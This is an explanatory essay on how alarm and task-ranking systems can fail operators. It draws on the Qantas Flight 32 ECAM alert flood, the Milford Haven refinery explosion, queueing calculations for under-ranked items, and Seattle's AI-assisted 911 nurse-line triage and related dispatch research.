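A ranking that works as designed can still leave an operator with more than they can take in. On 4 November 2010, Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. Four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc burst in the inner left engine of the Airbus A380. Fragments tore through the wing and belly and damaged about 650 wires, so systems well away from the engine failed too. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) explains how the aircraft ranked the resulting messages.

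### How the A380 ordered its messages

The A380's alerting system, ECAM, shows the crew alerts with procedures to follow. Its three alert levels closely resemble the warnings, cautions and advisories in the FAA's rules. Alerts at the highest level are red and the rest are amber, but those at the lowest level make no sound.

When several alerts arrive together, ECAM's built-in rules put the most important procedure first. The crew must finish it before starting the next, unless a more important alert arrives and replaces it on the screen. Long procedures at the top can leave less important ones out of view. ECAM also suppresses some alerts in certain phases of flight, such as take-off.

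In *QF32*, an interview with Shorrock (2019), the captain, Richard de Crespigny, said that about 40 checklists queued up within the first second and another 60 over the next few minutes, whereas a pilot in a simulator might do four. The pilots worked through the checklists without knowing how many more were underneath.

### What the crew did before landing

The flight continued for about 105 minutes after the engine failed. The voice recorder stored only two hours of audio and no longer had the early part of the flight, so the ATSB reconstructed the order of events from other data and the crew's memories.

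| Minutes after the failure | Main activity |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Level the aircraft and take manual control of engine power |
| 1–36 | Work through the ECAM procedures, in a holding pattern from minute 17 |
| 36–44 | Review a summary of failed systems and the resulting limits |
| 44–73 | Start the auxiliary engine that supplies electricity, then examine the systems one by one |
| 73–87 | Calculate the landing distance and check that the aircraft is controllable |
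| 87–106 | Leave the holding pattern, make more control checks and land |

The crew spent much of their time on the fuel system, at one stage keeping its display open for eight minutes while trying to understand the damage. Resetting the fuel computer also brought back procedures they had already completed. They eventually decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they weren't sure the system was intact.

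The hydraulics were confusing too. One procedure called for disconnecting two pumps on the outer right engine, on the opposite wing from the explosion. De Crespigny stopped the first officer and asked everyone to think about it for ten seconds. They checked the engine and hydraulic displays, decided that ECAM was probably working, and disconnected the pumps.

De Crespigny (2015) reports in *Technical* that the crew later learned the hydraulic system on that side had been working normally, and that a fluid reservoir on the other side that had appeared empty was full. Airbus told the ATSB that every ECAM message matched an actual condition of the aircraft. Both accounts could be right, because a cut wire is a real fault even if it makes a full reservoir look empty. But refilling or isolating the reservoir doesn't repair the wire, so a valid message can still lead to unnecessary work.

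### Why they asked what still worked

De Crespigny told Shorrock that the checklists had filled all his mental space and he could no longer work out how the failures affected one another. He remembered an idea from Apollo 13. After an oxygen tank ruptured on the spacecraft, flight director Gene Kranz told his team to stop worrying about what had gone wrong and concentrate on what still worked, according to the safety magazine Flight Safety Australia.

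To land, the crew needed enough fuel, wings, flight controls, wheels and brakes. They could now check each of these instead of keeping a hundred failures in mind. They had at least two and a half hours of fuel for each engine still running, which gave them time to investigate. They checked the fuel and engines every five minutes, and every ten minutes they reconsidered whether to stay in the air or land immediately.

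The ATSB's timeline suggests that the crew did much of this after working through the messages. Some of the messages were essential, such as those about lowering the landing gear by gravity. The ATSB concluded that the crew had worked as a competent team, and it did not criticise the order of the messages in its findings. Flight 32 is therefore better evidence of how much work a ranked list can leave for a crew than of a ranking nearly causing a crash.

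### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

An alarm flood also preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the control-room graphics did not give them an overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

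A control valve was also shut while the control system showed it as open. A better ranking might have made the flood of alarms easier to handle, but it could not have ranked an alarm for the shut valve, because the system recorded the valve as open.

### A cause listed below its symptoms

Suppose a cooling pump stops in a chemical plant. The task manager rates the stopped pump "medium" and its three consequences "high": a hot reactor, high pressure and a rising level in an overflow tank. The operator needs four minutes to correct each consequence, and each returns six minutes later. Restarting the pump takes two minutes and would end all three.

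An operator who follows the list finishes with the third consequence at minute 12, but the first returns at minute 10. From then on, at least one high-priority alarm is always waiting, so the operator never gets to the pump.

The remedy is to group alarms by cause. The software could put all four under "cooling pump stopped" and give the group the priority of its most serious alarm. Engineers can work out many of these links in advance, as Parsa and colleagues did with their network of alarms. But the operator shouldn't always fix the cause first. If a vessel could burst within a minute, the operator must release the pressure before restarting the pump, so the software should mark any alarm in the group that can't wait for the repair.

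Grouping would also reduce repetition. On Flight 32, an advisory about low oil in the burst engine kept returning after the crew had shut that engine down. A display that listed this under the engine failure would have given them one less item to consider.

However, grouping alarms can hide a second fault. If a blocked valve is also raising the pressure, the software may treat the pressure alarm as another effect of the pump fault. Any alarm that persists after the operator fixes the supposed cause should therefore return to the main list as a separate problem.

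### Linked items with separate scores

Two failures that are minor on their own can be disastrous together. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, either of which can power the whole building. If one fails, giving its repair a low priority may be reasonable because the other can take over. If the second fails too, a task manager that scores each fault separately will list two low-priority repairs, even though the hospital now has no backup power. Adding the scores doesn't solve the problem, because two low scores may still add up to less than one medium score.

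De Crespigny gave Shorrock similar examples from Flight 32. The aircraft had lost about 65% of its roll control, which the pilots use to bank it, and had three growing fuel imbalances. ECAM did not combine these problems to predict whether the pilots could still control the aircraft when they slowed to land. It also did not combine the damaged brakes with the excess landing weight to warn that the aircraft might run off the end of the runway.

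Scoring items separately can also make a situation look worse than it is. The crew calculated the landing distance with a separate program, which increased the distance for each failed system. For aircraft at or below the maximum landing weight, the program also added a safety margin for each failure. The crew first entered the maximum landing weight and nine failed systems, so the program added the margin nine times. The calculated distance was longer than the runway, and the program gave no result.

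They then entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes heavier. Above the maximum weight, the program applied the margin only once, and calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. The ATSB called the original method overly conservative and warned that it could lead a crew to delay landing or divert to another airport.

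Designers can address this by scoring the functions an operator needs, such as braking, steering and electrical power. The software adds up what remains of each function and raises its priority when too little is left. In the hospital, the second generator failure would reduce backup power to zero, so restoring that power would go to the top of the list. Writing a rule for every combination of alerts would be impractical, because a hundred alerts make 4,950 pairs, plus larger groups.

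A function display would show roughly what still works, but it needs reliable data. De Crespigny said that ECAM indicated the brakes were working better than they were. A display using the same data would have repeated the error, so it should also show how reliable each estimate is.

### Slow-growing harm and ratings that go out of date

A small problem that is growing can deserve attention before a larger one that is stable. Suppose one pipe leaks a steady 8 litres a minute, and another leaks 1 litre a minute but doubles every ten minutes. Ranking them by current flow puts the first pipe on top. After 30 minutes the leaks are equal, and after an hour the second pipe is losing 64 litres a minute.

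The software should rate each leak by how serious it is likely to be when the operator reaches it. If the operator is an hour away, the second leak should rank much higher than it would by its present size. A trend based on two early readings may be wrong, so the software could mark the leak as possibly growing and measure it again within a few minutes.

A rating can also become wrong just because time passes. In the invented alarm grid for process plants, an alarm for major harm gets a low priority if the operator has more than 30 minutes to act. Suppose the operator has 45 minutes. After 15 minutes the alarm should become medium, and after 35 it should be about to become high. Software that stores only the word "low" can't make these updates.

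It should store the deadline and re-rate the alarm on a timer. The timer has to be fast enough for the item:

| Re-rating interval | What happens to the alarm |
|---|---|
| Never | It stays low until the deadline passes |
| Every 30 minutes | It becomes medium at minute 30, and the next check comes 15 minutes after the deadline |
| Every 2 minutes | It becomes high at minute 36, with 9 minutes left to act |

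Each check should use a new reading where one is available. Otherwise, the software only counts down from an old estimate and will miss a tank that has started filling faster. If it can't get a new reading, it should show how old the last one is.

Constant re-rating can make a list hard to use because items move while the operator is reading them. The software could wait until the operator finishes the current task before reordering the list, and interrupt only for an item that can't wait that long. Similarly, the Flight 32 crew's five- and ten-minute checks let them regularly reconsider the plan without restarting it after every message.

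### How long does an under-ranked item wait?

An important item with a low rating can wait longer than it would if nobody had ranked the list. A simple queue illustrates how much longer.

Suppose one operator handles items that arrive at random. They take 10 minutes each on average and keep the operator busy 90% of the time, so about 5.4 arrive per hour. The software rates a third of them high and the rest low, so high-rated items take up 30% of the operator's time and low-rated ones 60%. The operator always finishes the current item before taking the oldest high-rated item, or the oldest low-rated one if no high-rated items are waiting.

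The handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short jobs are common and a few are very long. With this distribution, a job already under way has another 10 minutes to run on average, however long it has taken so far. There is a 90% chance that the operator is busy when a new item arrives, so the average wait for the current job to end is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes.

With no ranking, the new item also has to wait for everything already in the queue. The average number of items in a queue is their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait (Little's law). If the average wait is W minutes, the items ahead contain 0.9W minutes of work. So W = 9 + 0.9W, which gives a wait of 90 minutes.

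A high-rated item waits only for the current job and other high-rated items. If its average wait is H, then H = 9 + 0.3H, which gives about 13 minutes.

A low-rated item has to wait for the current job, the high-rated items already in the queue, the low-rated items ahead of it, and any high-rated items that arrive while it waits. If H and L are the average waits for high-rated and low-rated items, in minutes, then L = 9 + 0.3H + 0.6L + 0.3L. With H at about 13 minutes, L is about 129 minutes.

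The same steps produce the standard formulas for this kind of queue. Here R is the 9-minute wait for the current job, ρ is the total load of 0.9, and h is the 0.3 that high-rated items take up:

- no ranking: R / (1 − ρ) = 90 minutes
- rated high: R / (1 − h) = 13 minutes
- rated low: R / ((1 − h) × (1 − ρ)) = 129 minutes

A critical item that the software wrongly rates low therefore waits 129 minutes on average, compared with 13 minutes if it were rated correctly and 90 minutes if there were no ranking. The same calculation applies to an emergency caller or patient who is ranked too low, if their queue works the same way.

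Ranking can still help critical items as a group. Suppose the software wrongly rates 10% of them low and gives their places to the same number of routine items. The average wait for all critical items is then about 24 minutes, much better than 90. But the misrated tenth account for more than half of the critical items' total waiting time, and the average hides how long they wait. A service checking whether its ranking is safe should measure the longest waits among critical items as well as the average.

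The delay caused by a wrong rating depends heavily on the operator's workload. At 50% load, with a third of the items still rated high, the average waits are 6 minutes for high-rated items, 12 for low-rated ones and 10 with no ranking. Wrongly rating an item low then adds 6 minutes to its average wait, instead of nearly two hours. A task manager that seems safe on a quiet day may therefore be dangerous on a busy one, even if its error rate stays the same.

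### How far can the queue calculation be trusted?

The calculation assumes that there is only one operator, arrivals are independent, ratings never change, high- and low-rated items take equally long on average, and no item leaves the queue before the operator handles it. Emergencies often break several of these assumptions. For example, one fault can set off many alarms at once, and some alarms clear on their own.

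Changing the handling times or allowing interruptions changes the waits but not the basic pattern. If every item took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would halve to about 6 minutes for high-rated items, 64 for low-rated items and 45 with no ranking. If high-rated items could interrupt the current job, they would wait about 4 minutes to start, and low-rated items would wait about 133 minutes, including interruptions.

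The figures are also long-run averages, and a queue this busy takes days to reach them. They fit a call centre or hospital with steady demand better than a two-hour flight. A burst of items is a more realistic model of a short emergency. Suppose 12 items arrive together, each takes 10 minutes, and the software rates four of them high. The high-rated items wait 15 minutes on average and the low-rated ones 75. If the operator took all 12 in random order, the average would be 55. An under-ranked item again waits longer on average than it would without a ranking, although the difference is smaller.

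### Too many items in the top class

If software rates too many items high, the high rating becomes less useful and a wrong low rating becomes more dangerous. In the queue at 90% load, the average waits change as follows:

| Capacity taken by high-rated items | Wait if rated high | Wait if rated low |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 30% | 13 minutes | 129 minutes |
| 60% | 23 minutes | 225 minutes |
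| 80% | 45 minutes | 450 minutes |

Rating doubtful items high may be safer for each of those items, but it can delay real emergencies. If high-rated items take up 80% of capacity, a correctly rated emergency waits 45 minutes, and one that is still mistakenly rated low waits seven and a half hours.

One remedy is for engineers to limit the size of the top class when they assign the ratings, as with the target of 5% high-priority alarms. A fixed limit is less suitable during an emergency, because more items may be critical than the limit allows. The software should keep all of them in the top class and order them by latest start time. If they can't all be handled in time, it should warn the user and suggest calling for help.

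### Low items that never get their turn

In the queue at 90% load, low-rated items wait a long time but the operator eventually reaches them. This is no longer true if high-rated items alone take up all the operator's time. During an alarm flood, for example, a high-priority alarm might arrive every eight minutes and take ten minutes to handle. The operator falls further behind with each one and won't reach a low-rated item until the flood ends.

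An age bonus, like the one in SAP's task manager, can prevent this. In one simple version, the software treats each high-rated item as if it had arrived an hour earlier than it did, then sorts everything by arrival time. Only high-rated items that arrive within an hour after a low-rated item can then move ahead of it.

This protection makes other items wait longer. In the original queue, changing the order doesn't change the average wait over all items, which stays at 90 minutes. With a one-hour head start, the average waits for the two classes can differ by at most an hour. Low-rated items would wait no more than 110 minutes on average, but high-rated ones would wait at least 50, up from 13. On average, an under-ranked emergency would wait at least about 20 minutes less, and a correctly ranked one at least 37 minutes more.

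A longer head start better protects correctly ranked emergencies. It suits a queue where the main aim is to make sure no item waits forever. The right length also depends on how often the software under-ranks critical items, which a designer would have to measure.

Rechecking an old item's rating is usually better than automatically raising its priority. The check could show that a minor fault has become dangerous, or that it has gone away and can be removed from the list. But a busy operator may not have time. If the operator spent one minute checking each low-rated item, the load would rise from 90% to 96%, and the average wait across the list would rise from 90 minutes to about four hours. Software or a second person should therefore do most of the checking.

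### Items below the bottom of the screen

A small difference in score can decide whether an operator knows about an item. Suppose a task manager has 40 items but its screen has room for eight. The eighth item scores 7.1 and the ninth 7.0, a difference that may be due entirely to rounding or a rough estimate. The operator can compare the first eight and question their order, but can't question the ninth item's position without seeing it. Someone who tends to accept the machine's order has even less reason to look further down.

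An operator may not have time to read 40 items, so instead of lengthening the list, the screen could show how many items are hidden, how many of those have a high priority and how long the oldest has waited. ECAM's status page has a simple version of this, showing the word "MORE" when the information doesn't fit. A count would be more useful, because an operator would plan differently for one hidden item than for 60.

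Deadlines can also determine which tasks must be visible. If the eight visible tasks take five minutes each, the operator will need 40 minutes to finish them. Any hidden task that must start within those 40 minutes should appear on the screen now, even if its score is lower. Otherwise, it may appear too late.

Software can also hide items by withholding or removing them. After Flight 32 landed, ECAM continued to withhold some messages that the crew would normally have received once the aircraft had stopped and its engines were shut down. The last group becomes available five minutes after the final engine stops, and one damaged engine kept running for about three hours. The rule was meant to reduce distraction, but its designers had probably not expected an engine that nobody could switch off. A task manager should list the items it is withholding and the condition it is waiting for.

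An alert that disappears can also mislead. Airbus's training manual allowed pilots to treat a message that went away as no longer applicable. On Flight 32, nearly all the early warnings cleared about half a minute after the engine failed, then returned 27 seconds later. The first officer also noticed a fire warning for the burst engine that lasted only a second or two. A separate list of recently cleared alerts, with their times, would let the operator check whether a problem had ended or a sensor had briefly stopped working.

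### Problems that never reach the list

A ranking can't include a problem that the software hasn't detected. At Milford Haven, the control system had the wrong position for a valve. On Flight 32, some damaged sensors sent no signal, and de Crespigny said that ECAM often could not distinguish this from a reading of zero. A missing signal and a zero reading need different responses. If a tank is empty, the operator may have to stop a pump, but if the sensor has failed, the operator first needs another way to measure the level.

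Software can detect some of these problems by comparing readings that should agree. Suppose a valve appears open but a meter just beyond it measures no flow. Either the valve is faulty, one of the readings is wrong, or something else is blocking the pipe. The task manager can add "valve position and flow disagree" to the list without knowing which explanation is right. It should give this item the priority of the most serious plausible explanation until someone checks.

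An overview can reveal a problem even when no single reading has crossed its alarm limit. If 100 litres a minute enter a tank and only 80 leave, the tank is filling, whatever its level sensor shows. Monitoring the routine flying would have helped in the same way before the Everglades crash.

Some evidence comes from people instead of sensors. Cabin crew and passengers on Flight 32 saw fuel escaping from the left wing soon after the explosion. The cabin crew tried to call the captain, but the pilots did not answer. Later, the second officer went into the cabin to inspect the damage. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the leak on the seat-back screens, which showed the view from a tail camera. The second officer then looked at the wing from the lower deck and reported to the cockpit.

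A task manager should therefore let people add items by hand, even if they are not using the main screen. On an aircraft, a cabin crew member could add "fuel leaking from left wing" to the pilots' list without waiting for them to answer a call. The entry would need a high priority until a pilot had read it, because the software might have no sensor data to rate it with.

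## What has happened where software ranks emergency calls and patients?

Since December 2023, the Seattle Fire Department has used software on live 911 medical calls to suggest which callers dispatchers could transfer to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance right away. The software comes from Corti, a Danish company whose technology researchers had already tested in Copenhagen in a randomised trial of cardiac arrest alerts. A false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance to someone who didn't need one, because the alerts raised a call's priority. The Seattle prompts lower it, so a mistaken prompt can delay an ambulance for someone who needs one.

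### What Seattle's dispatchers see

According to Beekman's (2026) Seattle Times investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, the software analyses every 911 medical call. If it classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, the dispatcher sees an on-screen message, which they can ignore without penalty. Fire chief Harold Scoggins later told city council members that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*).

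The software sorts calls into two groups rather than ranking them, but the choice still works like a priority rating because it can affect how long a caller waits for an ambulance. Transferred calls go to a nurse line that American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs from Texas. The nurses can give advice, connect the caller to a doctor online, book a car to a clinic or order an ambulance. AMR normally faces penalties if its ambulances don't arrive within a set time, but in 2022 the fire department changed the contract to remove the time limit for ambulances ordered by the nurses. The city doesn't track how long these ambulances take, and some callers have waited hours.

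An under-ranked caller in Seattle therefore moves to a queue that the city can't see.

Officials have said that the software suggests the nurse line for some callers, but they have not described an alert for a dispatcher who is about to transfer someone dangerously ill to that line. A very sick person may wait for hours if the software wrongly prompts a transfer and the dispatcher agrees, whereas an ambulance may make an unnecessary trip if the software misses a minor complaint.

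### Did the prompts change priorities?

They probably did. In a 2024 Corti news release, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department told Beekman in May 2026 that the true figure was 32%. Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

A before-and-after figure can't show how much of the increase came from the software. Scoggins has described a rapidly rising call load, which would increase transfers even if dispatchers made the same decisions as before. The figure also doesn't show whether the extra callers belonged on the nurse line. Suppose a service used to transfer 1,000 callers a year and now transfers 1,320, a 32% increase. If the 320 extra callers all have minor problems, the change frees ambulances for other people. If 5% of them are seriously ill, it has also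 under-ranked 16 emergencies.

To distinguish these cases, the city would need to know what happened to people after the transfer. Assistant chief Chris Lombard said the department had no figures to share on whether the software had improved outcomes. Scoggins told the council that AMR was responsible for tracking such calls because they were "now out of our system". KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins acknowledged a gap in oversight.

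Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more readily than others. At a 2025 symposium, he said the prompts had not done so. He still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. That seems premature to me. More transfers may reduce demand for ambulances, but they aren't evidence that the software identifies the right callers, and mistakes would do more harm to sicker patients.

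In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, although she called 911 back several times. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she never received care, and AMR settled in 2026. The live prompts played no part in her death because they began the following year. But each time she called back, she provided new evidence and gave someone a chance to rate her case again. Council member Bob Kettle pointed out that without records of such waits, the city can't know whether hers was exceptional.

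### A warning in 2019

The fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and rebuilt its call-taking process around the company's software. At first, according to Lombard, it used the AI only on completed calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. The software could check many more calls than the small percentage staff could review.

That same year, a city technology officer warned the department that using AI on 911 medical calls could treat people unfairly. She knew of research showing that AI could reproduce or worsen bias based on traits such as race and gender, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended several safeguards, including a plan for telling the public, but the newspaper reports that they seem to have had almost no effect. Her memo also covered accents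 and disabilities, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The same article reports that experts want the city to suspend the software until the city completes a public evaluation.

The warning about accents and disabilities seems to apply to the system Scoggins described. If pace and tone affect the prompt, it may be wrong for a caller with a speech impairment, who may sound different from most callers in the training data. An accent could also lead the software to mistake one word for another. A patient who stays calm while seriously ill might sound less urgent than one who panics over something minor.

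The city has published no figures that confirm or rule out these possible errors. The most direct test would be to compare how often the software wrongly suggests the nurse line for different groups of callers. This again requires knowing what happened to the callers afterwards.

### What the city disclosed and reviewed

In late May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking, the fire department confirmed that it had used the live prompts without telling callers or holding a public review. The Urbanist reports that a city list of AI pilot projects included a fire department test of Corti for "audio analysis of non-emergency calls" and for triage, documentation and training. A resident who read the list would probably not have guessed that the software was analysing every 911 medical call.

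A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city has not assessed under this ordinance Corti's software, which helps decide whether a caller should get a quick response. It did review the fire department's ordinary dispatch software. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), written for the city auditor, describes how that software recommends what type of unit to send based on the caller's location and reported problem.

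### The department's reply

The department's main answer is that the dispatcher always decides. Lombard also called the department's use of AI during live calls conservative and said patients' confidential information was not at risk. Corti says its contract bars it from using Seattle's data to train models for other customers. Lombard promised more openness and said a planned AI note-taking tool for firefighters was going through the full city process.

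The dispatcher's final say matters because a person can catch an obvious mistake. But the department can't treat it as proof that the prompts do no harm. If the prompts increase transfers, as the department claims, then they influence dispatchers' decisions, and some wrong prompts will probably do so too.

Kettle's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September 2026. Kettle was mostly concerned about the nurse line itself. He wanted the city to track the waits for ambulances ordered by nurses and consider setting time limits, as some other cities do. Scoggins replied that AMR would have to agree, because it had signed a new five-year contract the previous year. "We haven't asked that question," he told Beekman, adding that the department could ask.

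Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the software. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the university had given no results or timetable by November, and that the mayor's office had promised an update in early 2027 on all city uses of AI.

### The cardiac arrest trial in Copenhagen

A randomised trial could resolve much of what is still unknown in Seattle, and Copenhagen had already run one. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher needs to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to start chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a machine-learning alert would help dispatchers recognise these calls. Sayre, Seattle's medical director, was one of the researchers.

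The trial covered 16 months from September 2018. For each second of a call, the software calculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the probability passed a set threshold, a program randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. A prominent alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen in one group, while in the other the software recorded the time of the alert but didn't show it. A dispatcher who accepted an alert had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

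The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests that had not happened in front of an ambulance crew. It missed about a quarter of all calls to the service because its servers were too small. On the calls it did process, it found more arrests than the dispatchers but also raised many more false alarms:

| Measure | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
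| Share of other calls correctly ruled out | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

More than four of every five alerts were wrong because cardiac arrests are rare. The software recognised 85% of 1,110 arrests, or about 940. It also correctly ruled out 97.4% of the roughly 168,000 other calls, but the remaining 2.6% produced nearly 4,400 false alarms. Software that screens calls for any rare emergency will have the same problem unless it makes very few errors on ordinary calls.

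### Why better detection didn't help the dispatchers

Blomberg and colleagues measured the effect of the alerts by comparing 654 calls in which the software had correctly detected a cardiac arrest. They excluded repeat calls and cases where someone had already started chest compressions, among others.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% | 0.15 |
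| Average time to recognise it | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 0.90 |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | 0.47 |
| Average time to begin instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.82 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognized the arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one that was hidden from them, which is the clearest sign of how little the alerts changed.

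The dispatchers recognised far more arrests in these groups than the 77.5% in the first table because the comparison included only arrests the software had detected, which were probably easier to recognise. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of every alert couldn't have produced that gain. Based on the numbers of calls, the plausible effect ranges from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

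The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups. What they learned from the alerts may have helped them on calls where they saw none, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were. Blomberg and colleagues raise this possibility and say they should have given the dispatchers more training.

The researchers also calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, 22 in the group that saw alerts and 32 in the group that did not. But the service would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A service with ambulances to spare might accept this, because early chest compressions can save a life. During a very busy hour, some of those ambulances would be needed elsewhere.

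The trial doesn't show why the dispatchers used the alerts so little. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reasons for its predictions, but the researchers did not test a version that did. They also did not measure whether false alarms slowed dispatchers on other calls.

Seattle could use the same design. For a few months, the software could hide a random half of its nurse-line prompts. Researchers should then compare how many callers in each group ended up in hospital, how many called 911 again and how long each waited for help. Hiding a prompt would only return the dispatcher to the way the department worked before December 2023. The comparison would need to include everyone the software selected, because leaving out its false alarms would hide the system's main danger.

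### Has anyone repeated the trial?

More recent research has not settled whether such software helps dispatchers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed work from around the world and found growing interest in language models and in systems that combine several kinds of data, but called for prospective tests under real conditions before emergency services adopt these systems routinely. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 review, found only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and starting the emergency response.

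Some of the new work concerns conditions other than cardiac arrest. In Norway, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a model for detecting strokes on past calls. Such a test can measure a model's accuracy, but it can't show how a dispatcher would have responded to its alert. In Copenhagen, software found 85.0% of cardiac arrests in a trial on live calls, close to the 84.1% it had found in an earlier test on past calls, but using it did not bring the expected benefit.

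### Software that answers the call first

Some American call centres use software to talk to callers on their non-emergency lines. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, an assistant called Ava has handled more than 200,000 such calls since late 2024, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Ava's maker, Aurelian, says it ranks the calls by urgency. People still answer every 911 call there, and a second program, Cora, checks whether they have collected all the necessary information.

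The county had good reason to want help, because non-emergency calls had risen by 90% in five years and the same dispatchers answered both the emergency and non-emergency lines. If Ava takes a report about a badly parked car, a dispatcher is free to answer a call about a heart attack. Ava doesn't have to rank its calls perfectly to provide this benefit, as long as it recognises the few that are really emergencies.

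In Kitsap County, a bot named Ava answers non-emergency calls and is supposed to transfer emergencies to a person. KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a caller reports following a drunk driver. Ava flags a potential emergency and asks the caller to stay on the line for a dispatcher. This shows how the transfer should work, but the more important measure is how many emergencies Ava fails to flag among thousands of ordinary calls.

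A similar system in Craighead County, Arkansas, made this kind of mistake. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that the system took close to 5,000 calls in almost two months and handled over half of them without a dispatcher. Soon after it started, it told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online. The county sends an officer to every crash, so the system had put these callers in the wrong category. Dispatchers now report such errors to managers, who fix them or pass them to the programmer.

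The Arkansas system transfers a caller immediately if it recognises a trigger word such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". A fixed rule is quick and easy to check, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But a caller can describe an emergency without using any of those words, for example by saying "My neighbour has collapsed and won't wake up". A longer list would catch more emergencies, but it would also transfer more callers who don't have one, such as people asking about a fire permit.

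These systems also lack a safeguard that Seattle has: a dispatcher who hears the caller before deciding whether to follow a prompt, and who may notice something the software missed. When software answers first and sends the caller to a website, a dispatcher may never hear the call. A call centre could reduce this risk by having people listen to a random sample of the calls that software completed alone. The sample must include calls that seemed to go well, since complaints will reveal only some of the mistakes.

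### What emergency crews hope for and fear

A call's rating also affects how the ambulance crew prepares. Dispatchers send the crew details by radio and on a screen in the vehicle, and the crew starts planning on the way. If software has labelled a call as minor, the crew may arrive expecting a less serious emergency than the one they find.

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, asked 25 emergency medical clinicians from public, private and volunteer services across the United States how they used technology at each stage of an emergency and what they would want from AI. The clinicians saw possible benefits for triage accuracy, coordination and training. They also worried about unreliable technology, privacy, legal problems, extra work and the loss of their professional judgement.

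One of their concerns was that AI might not consider the context of an emergency. Crew members work out what is happening from what they see, what bystanders tell them and what they hear over the radio, and each needs to know enough of this to anticipate what the others will do. If an assistant gives one member a new priority, the rest could be left working from the old one. The crew might then have to spend time discussing a change that the software was supposed to make easier.

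The interviews can help designers decide what to test, but they don't measure how often these problems happen. The clinicians were mostly imagining future systems, and Hou and colleagues note that AI is still uncommon in clinicians' work. We would learn more about systems like Seattle's from interviews with dispatchers who have used live prompts for years.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them, or to triage emergency patients. The duties attached to high-risk systems therefore cover hospitals as well as call centres.

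The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The design must enable those people to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. An organisation using the system must monitor how it works, assign competent people to oversee it and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Before using the system, a public body must also assess the possible effects on those people's fundamental rights.

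These rules don't apply to calls in Seattle, but they cover several steps missing there, including telling callers and assessing the risk of unfair treatment before the software is used.

Under the 2024 text, these duties would start to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. On the original timetable, a new call-ranking system would already have to comply in December 2026, while the postponement would give its maker and users up to another year. An emergency service buying such software should check the amended dates and could reasonably ask the maker to meet the requirements early.

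## Why do people follow a wrong ranking, and when do they override it?

Dispatchers in Seattle have the final say, but this protects callers only if dispatchers notice when a prompt is wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers have deliberately given pilots, students and doctors wrong advice to see how often they notice.

### Acting on a wrong prompt and missing a silent problem

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine gave no prompt.

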